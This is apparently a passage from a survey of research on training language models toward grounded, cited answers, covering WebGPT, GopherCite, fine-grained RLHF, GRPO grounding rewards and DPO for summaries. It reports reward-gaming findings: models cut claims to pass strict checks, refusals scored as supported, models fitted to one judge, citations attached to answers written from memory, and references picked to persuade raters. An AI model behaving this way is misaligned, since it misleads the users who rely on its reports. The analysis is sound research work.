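The results for WebGPT are similar. Raters compared answers from the largest model with those from the version trained only by imitation. They preferred the answers produced after reinforcement learning 58% of the time and the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to reward gaps of about 0.32 and 0.75, so sampling helped more than twice as much as reinforcement learning. Sampling had an advantage because each attempt could visit different websites, but the system had to browse 64 times to answer one question. Raters judged overall usefulness, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from sources supporting the answers better.

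Menick and colleagues also used the reward model to decide when GopherCite should decline to answer. When it answered only the highest-scoring 70% of questions, raters found more than 90% of its short answers and more than 80% of its ELI5 answers plausible and supported.

### What a quotation leaves unsettled

An answer can be supported by the source it quotes and still be false. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but 22.2% truthful and informative, one percentage point more than the original Gopher. GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It answered "burn them" when asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

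Requiring a quotation probably encourages this kind of error. Few web pages state that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a model that gave the true answer would have nothing to quote.

WebGPT's answers to TruthfulQA were both true and informative 54% of the time. Its raters were told to consider whether sources were trustworthy, while GopherCite treated any page the search returned as trustworthy, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, WebGPT relied on an unreliable source when it answered a test question about whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success. It said that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". Its other false statements were mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining information. Nakano and colleagues didn't measure how much rarer these mistakes were than in GPT-3's answers, because labelers had trouble spotting subtle ones.

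Searches also tend to return sources that agree with what the question assumes. Nakano and colleagues tested WebGPT on skeptical, neutral and affirming versions of questions about myths and conspiracy theories. It seemed to give more inaccurate answers to the affirming versions, which took the false belief for granted (for example, "When did the Chinese invent fortune cookies?"), but the sample was too small to be sure.

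### Separate rewards for separate faults

WebGPT's raters recorded several kinds of fault, but training used only their final choice. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained on this kind of detailed feedback in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They gave T5-large, a small model that predates GPT-3, ambiguous factual questions and passages containing the information needed to answer them.

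Workers marked three kinds of fault in the model's answers: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't confirm; and missing information. Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind. The same workers also compared pairs of answers, which provided the data for an ordinary reward model. Marking faults took about as long as comparing answers, roughly six minutes per question.

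An ordinary reward model gives one score at the end of an answer. With the separate reward models, the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_k w_k\,R_k(t) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_t$ is the token, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it and $w_k$ is the weight of reward model $k$. $R_k(t)$ is that model's score if a passage of text it judges ends at token $t$, and zero otherwise. Relevance gets a score after each clause or sentence, factual accuracy after each sentence, and completeness at the end. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting away from the SFT model.

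In the paper's example, a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model answers that it takes longer, which is false, and then explains that water boils at a lower temperature there, which is true. The first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for the error. The second gets 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for being correct, and the complete answer gets another 0.3. Training therefore discourages the false sentence and encourages the true one. An ordinary reward model gives the whole answer a single score of −0.35.

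| T5-large | Sentences without factual errors | Text without irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.9% | 51.3% | −0.05 |
| SFT, then RLHF with one overall preference | 78.1% | 48.2% | 0.10 |
| SFT, then RLHF with separate rewards | 81.6% | 51.3% | 0.14 |

The reward models used to train the last model also produced the scores in this table, which may inflate that model's results. But people who examined 200 answers also found fewer factual errors after both kinds of RLHF than after SFT, and the fewest with separate rewards. On overall quality, they preferred answers from the model trained with separate rewards in 30.5% of cases and from the one trained on overall preferences in 24.5%, and the rest were ties.

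The middle row is good evidence that preference tuning can make answers more faithful, because both models started from the same SFT model and the preferred answers were picked by workers rather than by a fact check. These preferences aren't typical of general ones, though, because the workers were told to base their choices on every error they could find. The reward model trained on their choices predicted the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time, yet tuning with it still reduced factual errors. It also made coherence and relevance slightly worse.

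The three rewards also compete. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter, and the share of sentences without factual errors fell from 86.0% to 76.0%. The passages supplied accurate material for longer answers here, whereas longer biographies written from memory often contain more errors. The model copied large amounts of text from the passages when the relevance reward was removed. Without the factuality reward, it tended to answer without using the passages and made up much more.

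### Strict checking and shorter answers

A stricter reward can make a model write less even when it has the document. Wang and colleagues selected web texts of 32,000 to 80,000 characters and had a language model write a question about each, asking for a summary, a comparison or an explanation of the text's reasoning, for example. They then trained two small models with a version of GRPO, using the reward

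$$R = C - 0.2\,F - 0.2\,D$$

where $C$ is 1 if the text supports every claim in the answer and 0 if even one claim lacks support. $F$ is 1 for faults such as garbled text. $D$ penalizes thin answers. It is 1 for a bare answer, 0.5 for one with some extra detail and 0 for a comprehensive one. A fact check sets most of this reward, so the results show what checking against a document can achieve, but not what people's preferences would do.

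Under this formula, a model might score higher by writing less. Suppose a bare answer has a 95% chance of being error-free. It scores 0.75 on average, so a comprehensive answer scores higher on average only if its chance of being error-free is above 75%. With twelve claims and independent errors, that requires almost 98% accuracy on each claim. Before training, the models were right on about 84% to 85% of claims on FACTS Grounding.

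| FACTS Grounding, before → after training | Answers with every claim supported | Claims supported | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | 35.0% → 82.3% | 85.2% → 95.4% | 14.2 → 6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.1% → 82.4% | 83.6% → 92.6% | 8.5 → 4.5 |

The share of MiMo-7B's answers that were fully supported more than doubled after training, and unsupported claims fell from about 2.1 per answer to 0.3. But supported claims also fell, from about 12.1 per answer to 5.9. A reader who needs a short, reliable answer would prefer the trained model, but one who wants a thorough account of a long report might not, especially if they can check the original.

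Wang and colleagues tried two ways to restore the detail. Rewarding more claims produced longer answers, but with the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared. When they instead rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, length changed little. They suspect the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the original model's answers contained so many errors.

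Some of the improvement may not be real. The same language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the answers during training and in the final test, so the trained models may have learned to score well with that judge in particular. Refusals also counted as fully supported answers. The trained models declined 20% to 30% of requests for biographies, but the paper gives no refusal rate for questions about documents. Training also included trivia and mathematics, so it is hard to say how much the questions about documents contributed.

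### Summaries

Summaries are easier to check than answers that combine several sources, because everything in a summary should come from one text. Gains on summaries may therefore not carry over to harder tasks.

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) used two lightweight automatic checks to choose the preferred summary in each pair. One measures how similar the summary is to the source, and the other estimates whether the source implies the summary. A model wrote two similar one-sentence summaries of the same text, and the pair was used for DPO training only if both checks scored the same summary higher. This filter removed 27% to 37% of the pairs.

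For summaries of Reddit posts, Ye and colleagues compared the result with models trained by RLHF on people's overall preferences. To measure consistency, they used AlignScore, an automatic check that was not used to choose the training pairs.

| AlignScore on Reddit summaries | Before preference training | RLHF on overall preferences | DPO on pairs where both checks agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
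| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |

Tuning on overall preferences lowered the score in all three models, while tuning on automatic checks raised it. This supports the view that the result is determined by who or what picks the preferred answers, but the two methods also used different training algorithms. The released Llama model had already gone through preference tuning, so its first column isn't a plain SFT baseline. On FactCC, another automatic measure, GPT-J improved slightly after RLHF, but the other two models got worse.

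When GPT-4o mini judged overall quality, the more consistent summaries won only 39% to 43% of comparisons with the RLHF summaries. According to its explanations, it chose the RLHF summaries because they included details that the others left out. If a similar judge had chosen the training pairs, it would often have favored the less consistent summary.

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, made the rejected summary in each preference pair by adding errors to a good one. A program replaced names and other specifics with false ones, then rewrote one or more sentences to include unsupported information. DPO on these pairs raised the share of supported statements from 73% after SFT to 77% with Qwen2.5-0.5B, and from 84% to 86% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With 3 and 7 billion parameters, DPO did no better than SFT, at 93% and 96%. These larger models had little room to improve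 on this test, so the result doesn't show that preference tuning stops working as models grow. A harder task, or errors taken from the larger models' own summaries, might reveal a benefit.

The most useful preference pairs differed in their facts but little else. In the TrueBrief experiments, the smallest model did best when the losing summary had false names and a lightly rewritten passage. Heavier rewriting brought little or no gain over SFT, perhaps because the model learned to recognize the style difference. Ye and colleagues raised BART's score on news summaries from 61.9 to 86.6 with closely matched pairs, but only to 72.0 when the losing summaries came from random sampling and looked very different. This fits the pilot study by Lin and colleagues, in which always preferring biographies written with a search tool increased false claims.

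### Whether the model used the passage it cites

A cited passage may not support the claim, or it may support the claim without having influenced it. A reader can check for the first problem by comparing the passage with the claim. When GopherCite gave 17 March 1977 as the date in a poem about a rugby match, it quoted lines that contained no date. The software guaranteed that the quotation was genuine, but not that it was relevant to the claim.

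Readers can't tell from the answer whether the model used the passage. GopherCite wrote its answer before the quotation, so it could answer from memory and then look for a matching sentence in its retrieved pages. Menick and colleagues say GopherCite's method doesn't guarantee that the model based its claim on the quotation. WebGPT collected its quotations before writing, so it is more likely to have used them, but it could still add facts from memory and attach a citation.

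One way to test faithfulness is to change the document and ask again. Suppose an article correctly dates the approval of the Ebola vaccine to 2019, and a researcher changes the year to 2018. A model that relies on the article will now answer 2018, while one that relies on memory may still answer 2019 and cite the article for it. The most useful response would report the article's date and point out that it seems wrong, so the researcher should read the answers before counting every answer that mentions 2019 as a failure.

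A reward that checks only whether the cited passage supports the claim can't distinguish between these models on the original article, because both give the right year and a good citation. That may not matter to a user who only wants a correct answer with evidence, but it does when the document is newer than the model's training data or when the user needs to know what this particular document says.

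To reward a model for citing the right documents, someone must first decide which documents are right. Liu and colleagues could do this in their CRAFT experiments because multi-hop benchmarks label the relevant passages in advance. No such labels exist for a long research report that draws on the open web. A reward could instead be based on checking each citation separately, but a model could then score well by citing sources for many obvious facts, or by citing only sources that support its answer. Nakano and colleagues warned that their training encouraged WebGPT to choose references that raters would find convincing, even if these didn't fairly represent the evidence. They suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

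Research reports also contain conclusions that no single quotation can support. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a claim that requires checking every president's occupation. Similarly, "No large trial has tested this drug in children" may be the most important sentence in a medical report, but a model rewarded only for claims with a matching quotation would learn to leave it out.
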